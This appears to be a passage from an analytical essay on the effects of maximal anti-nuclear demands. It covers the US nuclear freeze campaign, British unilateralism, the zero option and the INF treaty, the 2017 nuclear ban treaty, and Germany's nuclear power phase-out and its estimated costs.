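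Three weeks after passing the freeze, the House backed the recommendations of Reagan's Scowcroft Commission, including the deployment of 100 MX missiles. Maar takes this as proof that support for the freeze in Congress was mostly rhetorical. Some House Democrats, such as Les Aspin and Al Gore, saw it as a bargain in which they supported the missile in return for promises that the administration would negotiate more seriously, including on the build-down. They were closer to the moderate arms controllers than to the freeze campaign, and the freeze gave them bargaining power because the administration needed their votes.

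Moderate organisations were divided over the freeze. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that worked on arms control and nuclear safety, fully supported it. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, refused to back the 1982 California referendum because it thought the Senate should ratify SALT II first, but it had endorsed the freeze by October 1983. The 1982 House resolution was meant to satisfy both positions by calling for a freeze and for approval of SALT II.

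The moderates gained members and influence. SANE, which by then lobbied for particular arms control measures, continued to grow after 1984. Robert McFarlane, who later became Reagan's national security adviser, told Wittner that the administration needed "an arms control policy worthy of the name" to get weapons money from Congress. This is fairly direct evidence of a positive radical flank effect, since officials agreed to negotiate as a concession while they were fighting the freeze. But the Senate never ratified SALT II, the moderates' main treaty, and some of the members of Congress who gained most from the freeze used their influence to make a deal that saved the MX missile.

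### The White House counter-campaign

Reagan's officials took the campaign much more seriously than they admitted. In an April 1982 memo that Maar found at the Reagan Library, National Security Adviser William Clark suggested that the freeze might be the administration's "most important national security opportunity and challenge". McFarlane chaired a group drawn from the CIA, the Pentagon, the State Department and other agencies. He told its members and their deputies to make at least four public appearances each in major media markets within thirty days. In Wisconsin, White House staff pressed the governor and other candidates to oppose the state's referendum, although the administration denied campaigning against the referenda.

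In the memos, officials also discussed how to take over the movement's language. Red Cavaney of the Office of Public Liaison advised colleagues in April 1982 that they could not neutralise the freeze and should not mock its supporters, whose views often had a moral basis. James Cicconi, an aide to the chief of staff, argued that the administration would not co-opt a significant part of the movement unless it adopted the word "freeze". Others wanted to split the coalition. Peterson describes proposals to emphasise abortion, on which the Catholic bishops agreed with Reagan, to make them choose which issue to put first.

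Reagan's public tone softened during the same weeks. On 17 April 1982 he said that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and told protesters that he was with them. On 9 May he announced a proposal for the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START). Wittner attributes the change in tone to political pressure. Santese connects the START speech to the counter-campaign but notes that Reagan also aimed it at Congress and at European allies whose voters were protesting against new US missiles. Reagan had already promised such talks in November 1981, so the freeze probably affected their timing and presentation more than the decision to hold them. The conservative organiser Terry Dolan complained that the peace movement had co-opted the administration.

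That autumn Reagan also claimed that "foreign agents" had helped instigate the movement. He cited articles in Reader's Digest and a report by the House Intelligence Committee, whose chairman replied that the FBI and CIA had found no evidence that the Soviets directed or manipulated the movement. An FBI report declassified in March 1983 supported the chairman. The Soviet government did try to exploit Western peace movements, especially in Europe, but this does not show that it controlled the freeze campaign.

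The accusation does not seem to have reduced support for the freeze, which was as high in polls in 1983 as in 1982. SANE had lost prominent members in 1960 after a similar charge. Forsberg's insistence that the freeze bind both countries may have protected the freeze campaign, as she had hoped. Support from bishops, mayors and nurses' associations probably protected it too, because few people could imagine them as Soviet agents.

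### Missile defence and the election of 1984

On 23 March 1983, while the House was still debating the freeze, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for a system that would destroy Soviet missiles in flight. He said it could make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". He offered frightened voters a route to safety that, unlike the freeze, required no agreement with the Soviet government and no halt to the build-up.

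There is good evidence that some supporters of missile defence saw it as an answer to the freeze. Edward Teller, who had argued against a complete test ban in the 1950s, wrote to Reagan in July 1982 that defensive technology would be "a uniquely effective reply" to people who wanted a freeze. A writer from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, predicted that it would turn the movement inside out. Peterson concludes that SDI was partly a response to the freeze. The evidence about Reagan's motives is weaker. He had long disliked relying on the threat of retaliation, and Maar accepts that a defensive shield suited his beliefs. The movement may therefore explain the timing and language of the speech better than it explains the idea itself.

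Santese explains that the campaign's leaders struggled to mobilise people against SDI, a research project that seemed less concrete than a missile, and organised no public events specifically about it. Gallup asked its last question about the freeze in September 1984 and afterwards polled on SDI instead.

Press coverage of the movement fell sharply after 1983. In September of that year the Soviet military shot down a Korean airliner, which made it harder to win support for an agreement with Moscow. The Democratic presidential candidate, Walter Mondale, supported the freeze, but Reagan won 49 states in November 1984. Maar treats the result as a defeat from which the campaign never recovered. Cortright thinks this exaggerates the damage, since lobbying continued and Reagan had campaigned as a man of peace. In interviews used in Wittner's Boston Review article, Reagan's campaign strategist Richard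 Wirthlin said that public fear of nuclear war had been "a huge vulnerability". Reagan had dealt with it by election day by changing his language, and voters who wanted arms control no longer had to vote against him to show it.

The campaign merged with SANE in 1987.

### Whether the campaign secured its objectives

Wittner claims that by the early 1990s the freeze campaign had "succeeded in securing its objectives", because the United States and the Soviet Union had stopped testing, developing and deploying nuclear weapons and had reduced their arsenals. This claim is only partly true, and he says in the same article that the two countries never negotiated a freeze.

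| What the campaign wanted | What happened |
|---|---|
| No more tests | The Soviet Union last tested in 1990 and the United States in 1992 |
| No more production | The United States stopped making new warheads after safety and pollution problems closed its Rocky Flats plant in 1989; Russia continued to make them |
| No more deployment | The United States introduced the Trident II missile in 1990 and the B-2 bomber in 1993; Russia deployed a new land-based missile in the late 1990s |
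| Reductions after a freeze | The two countries cut their arsenals by more than a third between the mid-1980s and the mid-1990s |

The eventual arms reductions went further than the freeze would have. The campaign's demand on deployment was not met, and the end of American warhead production resulted more from environmental law than from arms control. The halt to testing is the outcome most clearly connected to the campaign. After 1985, freeze activists worked to cut off funding for tests, and Congress imposed a moratorium in 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

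### What caused the arms reductions

In December 1987, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty to eliminate their countries' intermediate-range missiles. The treaty's origins lay mostly in Europe. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed the START treaty, which cut long-range weapons. Wittner, Cortright and Maar give the anti-nuclear movement a large share of the credit. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf, in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998), argues more narrowly that protest has at times pushed US governments to seek arms talks.

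Bush gave a different explanation in 1992, saying that the government had ignored "the nuclear freeze crowd" and that the policy of peace through strength had worked. The historian John Lewis Gaddis has also credited Reagan's firmness. On this account, the build-up convinced Soviet leaders that they could not win an arms race. Wittner replies that Gorbachev and two senior Soviet officials, Anatoly Chernyaev and Anatoly Dobrynin, denied that American military power had intimidated them. Their denials are not conclusive, since few leaders would admit to this. But the build-up produced no treaty in its first four years, before Gorbachev took office.

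Other historians, including Paul Lettow, emphasise Reagan's own wish to abolish nuclear weapons. In 1945 Reagan had belonged to a group that favoured abolition, so the freeze movement did not give him the idea. Yet he spent his first two years in office expanding the arsenal. In the autumn of 1983, as Wittner reports, he told Secretary of State George Shultz that he might go to the Soviet leader and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons if the situation grew more heated and arms control was still an issue. The remark supports both explanations, because Reagan was willing to consider abolition when most of his advisers were not, and he mentioned political pressure as the reason to act.

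Gorbachev's arrival in March 1985 fits the timing best. By then Reagan was already president, the build-up was well under way and the freeze campaign was past its peak, so the main change was in the Soviet leadership. Wittner argues that the movement influenced Gorbachev too, and quotes him as saying that his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of physicians, scientists, ecologists and antiwar organisations. Gorbachev did meet Western campaigners often and took some of their advice. But he also had a failing economy and a heavy military budget, and he had reason to flatter his Western audiences. Even if his account is accurate, it describes an international movement of which the American freeze campaign was only one part.

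Peterson objects that Wittner gives the movement too much credit for ending the arms race, because it failed to influence policy in Reagan's second term. This objection is probably too strong, since Congress was still restricting the MX and Shultz was warning Reagan that Congress would not fund major weapons without meaningful negotiations. Shultz later said that the difficulty of deploying land-based missiles made him want a START agreement more. He had opposed the freeze, so his statements carry some weight.

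Knopf's argument fits this evidence better than the claim that the movement won the treaties. The freeze campaign helped make Reagan negotiate sooner and speak more cautiously, and it made new missiles harder to fund. But the talks produced no agreement for nearly three years after he announced his START proposal, and the Soviet negotiators left in late 1983. Without a Soviet leader who wanted large reductions, American public pressure would probably have kept producing proposals that Moscow refused.

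## Demands to abolish nuclear weapons, from British unilateralism to the 2017 ban treaty

The American freeze campaign would have let both superpowers keep the weapons they had. Other campaigns wanted to eliminate Britain's nuclear weapons, medium-range missiles in Europe or, later, all nuclear weapons. The British campaign was the earliest, and its demand was unilateral, meaning that Britain should disarm whatever the Soviet Union did.

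### Unilateral disarmament and the Labour Party

The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) began in London in early 1958, with the philosopher Bertrand Russell as its president. It wanted Britain to give up nuclear weapons without waiting for other countries, and its supporters hoped others would follow. Each Easter its supporters marched between London and the weapons laboratory at Aldermaston. CND kept to conventional tactics, but in 1960 Russell resigned as president and helped found the Committee of 100, which organised illegal sit-down protests.

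CND's best chance of changing government policy was through the Labour Party, then in opposition. In October 1960 Labour's conference narrowly voted to reject any defence policy based on nuclear weapons. The result was a poor guide to members' opinions, because trade unions cast most of the votes in large blocks. The party leader, Hugh Gaitskell, promised to "fight and fight and fight again" to reverse the decision. His allies organised within the unions, several of which changed sides, and the 1961 conference overturned the policy by more than two to one. Labour won the 1964 election and went ahead with the Polaris missile submarines that the Conservatives had ordered.

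CND shrank after the 1963 test ban treaty, as SANE did in the United States. CND revived when NATO decided in December 1979 to station American cruise missiles in Britain and elsewhere in Europe, and Margaret Thatcher's government chose in 1980 to replace Polaris with the larger Trident system. Its national membership rose from about 4,000 in 1979 to around 100,000 in the mid-1980s.

Michael Foot, one of CND's founders, became Labour leader in November 1980. The party's 1983 manifesto promised to cancel Trident, refuse cruise missiles and carry out a "non-nuclear defence policy" within one parliament. It also promised to include Polaris in disarmament talks. Labour's leaders disagreed in public about whether they would scrap Polaris if the Soviet Union offered nothing in return. During the campaign, James Callaghan, a former Labour prime minister, rejected unilateral disarmament.

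### What unilateralism cost Labour in 1983

Labour had its worst share of the vote since 1918, nearly 15 points behind the Conservatives.

| Election | Labour's policy on British nuclear weapons | Labour's share of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Keep Polaris, with no plan to replace it | 36.9% |
| 1983 | Cancel Trident; no nuclear weapons within one parliament | 27.6% |
| 1987 | Cancel Trident and retire Polaris | 30.8% |
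| 1992 | Keep nuclear weapons while negotiating reductions | 34.4% |

Defence mattered to voters in 1983. The political scientist Ivor Crewe found in a BBC and Gallup survey that nearly two in five voters named defence among the most important issues, compared with about seven in ten for unemployment. Those who named defence strongly preferred the Conservatives. Their answers probably exaggerate the effect of defence on their votes, since people tend to prefer the policies of a party they already support. In *How Britain Votes* (1985), Heath, Jowell and Curtice used the British Election Study, a large academic survey, to argue that voters respond more to a party's general character than to particular policies. If they are right, unilateralism hurt Labour mainly by making it look extreme and divided.

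The timing suggests that the party split did more harm. In March 1981 four former Labour cabinet ministers founded the Social Democratic Party, which then allied itself with the Liberals. By December 1981 Gallup put Labour below 25 percent, lower than its eventual result. The Falklands War began the following April, and the manifesto came more than a year after that. However, unilateralism was one of the reasons for the split, along with Labour's policy on Europe and changes to its internal rules. Treating the split and the defence policy as separate causes therefore understates the effect of the defence policy.

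Researchers disagree about how much the Falklands War helped the Conservatives. Sanders, Ward and Marsh (1987), in *Government Popularity and the Falklands War*, estimated that the war gave the party at most three points for about three months, and attributed most of its recovery to the economy. Clarke, Mishler and Whiteley (1990) found a larger effect in *Recapturing the Falklands*. On either estimate, the war explains the Conservatives' recovery better than it explains Labour's collapse, which happened before the war.

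Unilateralism probably lost Labour votes, but it almost certainly did not decide the election. The party abandoned the policy in 1989 and lost again in 1992. Its share of the vote had risen by then, but the party had also changed much else, including its economic policy.

Labour's policy looks worse as a strategy in light of public opinion on the individual weapons. Polls in the early 1980s often found majorities against cruise missiles and against Trident, but only about a quarter of the public wanted Britain to disarm alone. Labour had combined two popular partial measures with an unpopular maximal demand. Michael Heseltine, who became defence secretary in January 1983, exploited this by calling CND's supporters "one-sided disarmers" and setting up a unit in his ministry to argue against them. Labour moderates who opposed Trident but wanted to keep some deterrent had to defend a policy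 they did not believe in or leave the party.

### The European missile protests

The cruise missiles that revived CND were among 572 American missiles that NATO planned to place in five European countries from late 1983. The plan was a response to the Soviet Union's new SS-20 missiles, and NATO also offered to negotiate limits on both. Hundreds of thousands of people marched in Bonn, Amsterdam, London and other cities in the autumn of 1981, and larger crowds marched two years later. Women set up a protest camp at the Greenham Common air base in England, where they blocked the gates and cut the fences.

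Some protesters wanted NATO to cancel its missiles whatever the Soviet Union did. Others, including the group European Nuclear Disarmament, wanted both sides' missiles removed. Social democratic parties in much of Western Europe came to support the movement, and allied governments pressed Washington to negotiate seriously. Kenneth Adelman, who directed the US arms control agency, told Wittner for his Boston Review article that these governments were "scared to death" of their publics.

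The protesters did not stop the missiles. In 1983, voters in West Germany and Britain returned governments that supported deployment, and the first missiles arrived that November. The Soviet negotiators then walked out of the talks. Only the Dutch government, which doubted that its parliament would agree, put off its decision until 1985.

### How the zero option became binding

On 18 November 1981 Reagan had offered to cancel the American missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped all of its own intermediate-range missiles. Under this "zero option", the Soviets would have had to destroy weapons they had already deployed in exchange for the United States cancelling weapons it had not yet installed.

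Several officials expected Moscow to refuse. Secretary of State Alexander Haig objected that the offer was "not negotiable" and would look like propaganda. Thomas Graham of the arms control agency later called it "a formula for stalemate", and a senior CIA official said that some of its designers wanted a refusal so that deployment could go ahead. The presidential directive that set out the offer contained no fallback position. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, however, feared the Soviets would accept. He wanted the missiles deployed, and the proposal's main advocate, Pentagon official Richard Perle, had to persuade him to support it, according to Wittner's *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement*.

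Other officials denied that they had designed the proposal to fail but agreed that the protests had influenced it. Reagan's aide Michael Deaver called the proposal "our response to the antinuke people", according to The Nation's *How We Ended the Cold War*. On the night of the announcement, Richard Burt of the State Department told the activist Mary Kaldor that the idea had come from her movement's banners, which read "No cruise, no Pershing, no SS-20". Burt was joking, and West German Social Democrats had also been discussing a zero solution, but the administration had plainly adopted a maximal demand to reduce the pressure for it. This co-optation was unusual because the officials took over the whole demand and relied on the Soviet government to reject it.

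The offer became hard to withdraw because NATO governments had used it to justify the missiles. Robert McFarlane said the most plausible case for deployment was a willingness "to do away with it". Governments could tell their parliaments that the missiles were necessary only because Moscow had refused zero. If the United States had then refused zero itself, it would have confirmed the protesters' claims about its motives. The offer was also simple enough that anyone could see whether a Soviet reply met it, which made it even harder to withdraw.

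For several years this commitment had no practical effect. In March 1983 Reagan proposed equal numbers of missiles as an interim step, while keeping zero as the stated goal, and the Soviets rejected that too. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped insisting that any agreement on these missiles also cover Reagan's missile defence programme. According to notes from the Politburo, the Soviet leadership, he called the move "our response to the state of public opinion around the world". Shultz later wrote that abandoning the zero offer then would have been "political dynamite". Thatcher also disliked the zero offer, and admitted she had supported it hoping that the Soviets would never accept.

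Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty that December. It eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, nearly 2,700 of them by 1991. Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger were among its critics, but The Nation reports that more than 80 percent of the public approved, and the Senate consented by 93 votes to 5.

The public commitment was necessary to this outcome but not sufficient. Reagan, unlike Perle, wanted to get rid of nuclear weapons, and earlier Soviet leaders went more than three years without accepting the offer. Supporters of NATO's policy argue that Moscow would have had little reason to give up its SS-20s if the protesters had kept the American missiles out. This is a strong objection to giving the movement sole credit. The protests help explain why the United States made the offer, and the deployment gave the Soviet Union a reason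 to accept it.

The treaty lasted until August 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of violating it.

### A ban without the states that own the weapons

The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition that began in Australia in 2007, had no such offer to exploit. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) commits its members to negotiate towards disarmament, but it recognises five countries as nuclear-armed states. Its conferences work by consensus, so any one of the five can block an agreement. ICAN and sympathetic governments, including those of Austria and Mexico, turned to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can act over any country's objection.

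Campaigners for the 2017 treaty followed the model of the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions, which other countries had concluded without the United States, Russia or China. They first drew attention to what nuclear explosions do to people, then sought a legal ban. They expected the ban to stigmatise nuclear weapons, so that banks would stop financing the manufacturers and allied governments would find it harder to host the weapons or rely on them. They also expected the nuclear-armed states to come under pressure eventually from their own citizens and allies.

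On 7 July 2017, 122 countries voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. The nuclear-armed states and almost all their allies had boycotted the negotiations, so the countries that voted for the ban had no nuclear weapons to give up. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) won the Nobel Peace Prize that year. The treaty took effect in January 2021. It binds only its members, which may not develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or host another country's.

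By 30 November 2026 the treaty had 75 parties and 26 more signatories that had not ratified it, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). It had gained only two parties since February 2025, when it had 73, according to the United Nations' *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*. The slogan on ICAN's website, "Most countries support the nuclear weapons ban", is accurate if signatories count as supporters, but the treaty binds only about two-fifths of UN members. All nine nuclear-armed states remain outside it, as do the NATO countries, Japan, South Korea and Australia, according to Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026).

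The parties opened their first review conference in New York on 30 November 2026, with South Africa presiding. Kazakhstan and Kiribati were promoting one of the main proposals, an international trust fund for victims and for cleaning up contaminated land, according to Qazinform's *Kazakhstan reaffirms nuclear disarmament commitment at first TPNW review conference*. The final document was still unsettled on 3 December, the day before the conference was due to close. The UN disarmament office could not say whether the document would mention North Korea, according to 조's report for Voice of America's Korean service, *유엔 군축 고위대표 “북한 추가 핵실험 배제 못 해”…CTBT 비준·NPT 복귀 촉구*. Even if the parties approved the fund, they would need several more months to agree on its rules.

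### Evidence of the treaty's effects

The ban has not reduced any country's arsenal. More than 12,000 warheads remain, and allAfrica reports that the total is expected to grow. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026 without a successor. Governments that favour gradual reductions have therefore not gained from the more radical demand either, although poor relations between the nuclear powers would probably have prevented new agreements anyway.

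Public support for the ban is broad, but governments can weaken it by criticising the treaty. In *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (2022), Stephen Herzog, Jonathon Baron and Rebecca Davis Gibbons tested how such criticism and information about other people's views affected Americans' support for joining. Most favoured joining before they heard the criticism, which reduced their support. In a similar experiment by the same researchers in Japan, about 75 percent favoured joining. Arguments against the treaty lowered that figure but did not produce a majority against it.

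*When Do the Dutch Want to Join the Nuclear Ban Treaty?* (Onderco et al., 2021) found that Dutch people were much more supportive of joining if NATO allies or nuclear-armed states also joined. British voters had shown a similar reluctance to disarm alone in the 1980s. None of these surveys shows that the treaty changed anyone's mind about nuclear weapons, because they measured opinions of the treaty and had no comparison with a world without it.

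Some investors have withdrawn from companies that make nuclear weapons. In January 2018, six months after the vote, the Dutch pension fund ABP announced that it would sell its holdings in them, citing changes in society. Its decision fits ICAN's theory well, because the Dutch government had voted against the treaty. But Norway's sovereign wealth fund had begun excluding such companies more than a decade earlier, so investors did not need a treaty to do this. ICAN still counts well over 200 financial institutions that invest in or lend to the manufacturers. These companies depend mainly on government contracts, and since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, European governments have urged investors to put more money into defence.

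The stigma has spread mostly among governments that were already sympathetic. In March 2025 the treaty's members declared that nuclear deterrence threatens everyone's survival, which MeteoWeb's *La riunione del TPNW respinge le armi* (2025) calls the strongest condemnation of deterrence by any multinational forum. Sweden voted for the treaty in 2017 but decided two years later not to sign, and has since joined NATO. Germany and Norway sent observers to the members' first two meetings but not to the third.

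### The dispute over the Non-Proliferation Treaty

NATO governments object that the ban divides countries that should be defending the NPT together. Nearly every country belongs to the NPT, including the five nuclear-armed states it recognises, and its inspections give countries some assurance that their neighbours are not building a bomb. Critics fear that a rival treaty will draw diplomatic effort away from it and deepen the disagreement between countries that rely on American nuclear protection and countries that reject it. They also argue, much as CND's critics did, that campaigners can put far more pressure on democracies than on Russia, China or North Korea, so stigmatising nuclear weapons, if it worked, would disarm only one side.

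ICAN and its allies reply that the ban carries out the NPT's promise of disarmament, which the nuclear-armed states have neglected for more than fifty years. Participants at the ban treaty's 2026 review conference affirmed that the two treaties complement each other, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*. The conference's president, Xolisa Mabhongo, argues in Jiji Press' *Chair of Nuke Ban Treaty Review Demands Political Leadership* that nuclear deterrence itself "increases the risks of proliferation".

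The reply is convincing on the law, since a country can obey both treaties at once, but the objection is mainly about politics, and the political record is mixed. The NPT's review conferences failed in 2015, 2022 and 2026. The 2015 conference failed over a dispute about the Middle East, two years before the ban treaty, and Russia blocked agreement in 2022 because of wording about a Ukrainian nuclear plant. The ban treaty does not appear to have caused the 2026 failure. Participants seldom acknowledged it, according to the news agency IPS, and the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* describes a late draft that kept a reference to it while weakening other passages on disarmament.

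Still, the division is real, and it extends to countries that say they want abolition. On 3 December 2026 the General Assembly adopted Japan's annual resolution calling for the elimination of nuclear weapons, with 148 votes in favour. Jiji Press' *U.N. Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* reports that South Africa, which was presiding over the ban treaty's conference that week, voted against it. ICAN has criticised earlier versions of the resolution for weakening disarmament commitments that the nuclear-armed states had already made. Japan did not send even an observer to the conference.

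## Germany's nuclear power phase-out

Germany's anti-nuclear movement won a ban on an industry that was already supplying about a quarter of the country's electricity, whereas the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons binds no country that owns them. Campaigners wanted every nuclear plant closed, and utilities shut down the last three reactors on 15 April 2023. Their demand had an advantage over the nuclear freeze because one national parliament could grant it without the consent of a rival state.

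### From Wyhl to the Greens

In 1974 the West German government planned for 45,000 to 50,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 1985, roughly twice what the country ever built. A demand to close every plant therefore went far beyond anything the government was considering.

The movement's first large success came at Wyhl, a village in the wine-growing south-west, where farmers feared that steam from a reactor's cooling towers would damage their vines. On 18 February 1975, a day after construction began, several hundred people occupied the site. Police removed them two days later, but that weekend about 28,000 people came to protest, and many of them retook the site and stayed until November.

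A court temporarily halted construction in March 1975, and another ruling in 1977 required a stronger containment structure. Higher courts eventually sided with the builders, but the delay defeated the project. By 1983 the state's premier was saying that the region did not need the plant, and it was never built.

Anti-nuclear protests elsewhere in West Germany had mixed results. In March 1979, days after the Three Mile Island accident in the United States, about 100,000 people demonstrated in Hanover against a nuclear fuel reprocessing plant planned for Gorleben. The state's conservative premier dropped the plan that May, saying the plant was technically feasible but politically impossible. At Brokdorf, near Hamburg, a reactor opened in 1986 despite years of protest and violent clashes with police. The movement combined a maximal demand with disruptive tactics from the start, so the effect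 of the demand cannot be separated from that of the tactics.

Activists from the anti-nuclear movement and other movements founded the Green party in January 1980. West Germany's voting system gave seats to any party with at least 5 percent of the vote, and the Greens entered the federal parliament in 1983 with 5.6 percent. German campaigners could therefore elect their own representatives and compete with the Social Democrats for votes, whereas British campaigners for unilateral disarmament had needed to win over the Labour Party.

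The Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 spread radioactive contamination over large parts of Germany. The Social Democrats, who had promoted nuclear power when they were in government, resolved that August to abandon it within ten years. The conservative federal government created an environment ministry and kept the reactors running.

### The agreement of 2000 and its reversals

The Social Democrats and Greens formed a federal government in 1998. Reactor operators had unlimited licences with strong legal guarantees, and ordering immediate closures could have led to large compensation claims, so the government negotiated with them. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Germany*, the industry wanted an average reactor lifetime of 35 years and settled for the equivalent of 32. The two sides announced the agreement in June 2000 and signed it a year later, and parliament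 made it law in 2002.

| Law | Effect on the reactors |
|---|---|
| 2002 | No new plants; a cap of 2,623 billion kilowatt-hours on output from the 19 operating reactors |
| 2010 | An average of 12 more years for the 17 reactors that remained |
| 2011 | Eight reactors closed at once, the other nine by the end of 2022 |
| 2022 | The last three allowed to run until 15 April 2023 |

The 2002 law limited reactors' output but set no closing dates. Operators could postpone a closure by running a reactor less, so several old reactors were still running when a coalition friendlier to nuclear power took office in 2009. Chancellor Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' operating lives in autumn 2010, despite large protests.

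The Fukushima accident began on 11 March 2011. Three days later Merkel suspended the extension for three months, and on 15 March the government announced that the oldest reactors would go offline. On 27 March voters in Baden-Württemberg, the state that includes Wyhl, ended 58 years of rule by Merkel's Christian Democrats. The Greens doubled their share of the vote to 24 percent and took the premiership of a state for the first time. On 30 June the federal parliament approved the new phase-out by 513 votes to 79. Most of the votes against it came from the Left Party, which wanted a faster phase-out.

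### Why protest became law

Fukushima explains the timing of the 2011 decision, but not why Germany chose to close all its reactors. Britain kept planning new ones after the accident. Johnstone and Stirling (2015) call the difference between the two countries' nuclear policies perhaps the most striking contrast in European energy politics. Germany already had a mass movement, a party that owed much of its support to the issue, and a recent law that Merkel could largely restore. Without these, the government would probably have ordered safety improvements instead, as France did.

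The election in Baden-Württemberg made delay risky for Merkel. According to leaked minutes of a meeting with industry leaders, her economics minister linked the suspension to the coming state elections, although the industry federation said the minutes misquoted him. Merkel said she had changed her mind because a technologically advanced country had failed to control the risk. Both motives may have been real. The suspension came before the vote, but her party was still defeated there, which gave her even less reason to defend the extension.

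Courts and licensing authorities had a slower effect. Litigation made reactors slower and more expensive to build, and in 1988 a court closed the Mülheim-Kärlich reactor after about a year of commercial operation because its permit was faulty. Construction of the country's last three reactors began in 1982. Weak growth in electricity demand also discouraged new orders, and American utilities stopped ordering reactors around the same time without a national ban. The 2002 law's ban on new plants therefore probably changed little, and the campaign's main effect was to close working reactors early.

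### What happened to the moderate options

In the 1970s and early 1980s, moderate critics asked for stricter safety rules, more energy saving and no further expansion until the country had somewhere to put the waste. In 1980 a parliamentary commission recommended postponing the basic decision about nuclear power for about a decade. After Chernobyl, the main moderate position became a gradual exit, which the government and the utilities agreed on in 2000.

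Many campaigners denounced that agreement because it let reactors run for up to two more decades. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, partly supports their view, describing the agreement as a compromise that "saved face for the government" and secured the plants' operation for many years. In 2001 protesters blocked a train carrying nuclear waste to Gorleben, although the Green environment minister had asked his party not to join them. Unlike the 1963 test ban treaty in the United States, the agreement did not weaken the demand for a ban. It established in law that nuclear power would end, and after Fukushima the dispute was mainly about the date.

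Another moderate option was to close Germany's oldest reactors, several of which lacked proven protection against the crash of even a small aircraft, and keep the newest ones until the coal plants had closed. Instead, under the 2011 law, Germany closed all its reactors first. Parliament passed a law to end coal power only in 2020, with a final date of 2038.

By 2022 the phase-out was difficult to reverse. Two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the economics and environment ministries, both led by Green ministers, advised against keeping the last three reactors running. The industry association KernD (2022) published a section-by-section reply to their assessment. The coalition argued until October, when Chancellor Olaf Scholz ordered an extension of three and a half months.

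### What replaced the lost electricity

The cost of closing a reactor depends on which other plants generate electricity in its place. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, estimated this from hourly records of power plant operations. One of the three economists explains the method in a separate summary, Deschenes's *Out of phase* (2022):

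1. They trained a machine-learning algorithm on data from 2010 to 2019 to predict each plant's output from electricity demand, coal and gas prices, renewable output and the limits of the transmission network.
2. They used it to predict every plant's hourly output in two scenarios, one with the phase-out as it happened and one in which the reactors kept running after 2011.
3. They attributed the difference between the scenarios to the phase-out and calculated its effects on costs, emissions and health.

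The Toulouse School of Economics notes in *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* that the research also accounted for where local air pollution spread. This matters because the same pollution does more harm near a city than in the countryside.

The economists found that coal plants and net electricity imports replaced most of the lost output through 2019, even after allowing for faster investment in renewables. They put the social cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. Wholesale electricity prices also rose.

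The often-quoted figure of 1,100 additional deaths a year comes from an earlier working paper, which covered ten closures between 2011 and 2017. The Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year* reported the working paper's estimate of the total cost as $12.2 billion a year, including $8.7 billion from pollution. That total, about €11 billion at the time, is well above the top of the published range. The published abstract gives no number of deaths. The working paper's figures imply a value of nearly $8 million per death, so the total depends heavily on the value economists assign to a life.

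The cost of the 2011 law also depends on what it is compared with. Comparing it with a scenario in which these reactors keep running measures the cost of abandoning the 2010 extension. The cost would be smaller compared with the 2002 timetable, because the 2002 law would have closed several of the reactors during the 2010s anyway.

The pro-nuclear group WePlanet gives much larger totals. In *Graveyard silence or calm before the storm?*, it claims more than 20,000 deaths since 2011 and 730 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from replacing 800 billion kilowatt-hours of nuclear electricity. Over some fourteen years, the deaths come to roughly 1,400 a year, not far above the working paper's estimate. The emissions come to about 0.9 tonnes per thousand kilowatt-hours, which is typical of a coal plant, so the claim implies that coal replaced nearly all the nuclear electricity, with little from gas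 or imports. The European Union also caps total emissions from power stations, so some of the extra German emissions probably displaced emissions elsewhere, although the cap did not protect people downwind of German coal plants from air pollution.

The phase-out also reduced the risk of an accident, but Jarvis and colleagues concluded that policymakers would have to overestimate the risk or cost of an accident significantly to think this worth the costs. A rough calculation supports them. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of Fukushima at 21.5 trillion yen, then about €175 billion. For the phase-out to be worth €3 billion to €8 billion a year, the reactors would otherwise have had to cause an accident that expensive every 20 to 60 years. The world's reactors had two accidents of the highest severity in more than 14,000 reactor-years up to 2011, which for ten reactors would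 mean one in about 700 years. Two accidents are too few for a reliable rate, and an accident near a large German city could cost far more than Fukushima did, but the required rate is more than ten times the historical one.

### Whether nuclear power would have been cheaper

Emblemsvåg's *What if Germany had invested in nuclear power?* (2024) makes a more ambitious comparison, covering 2002 to 2022. Emblemsvåg estimates that Germany spent €387 billion on building and running wind and solar power and about €310 billion on subsidies, a total of €696 billion after rounding. He compares this with keeping the reactors Germany had in 2002, and with keeping them and also building new ones. He concludes that Germany could have halved its spending and cut its remaining emissions by 73 percent.

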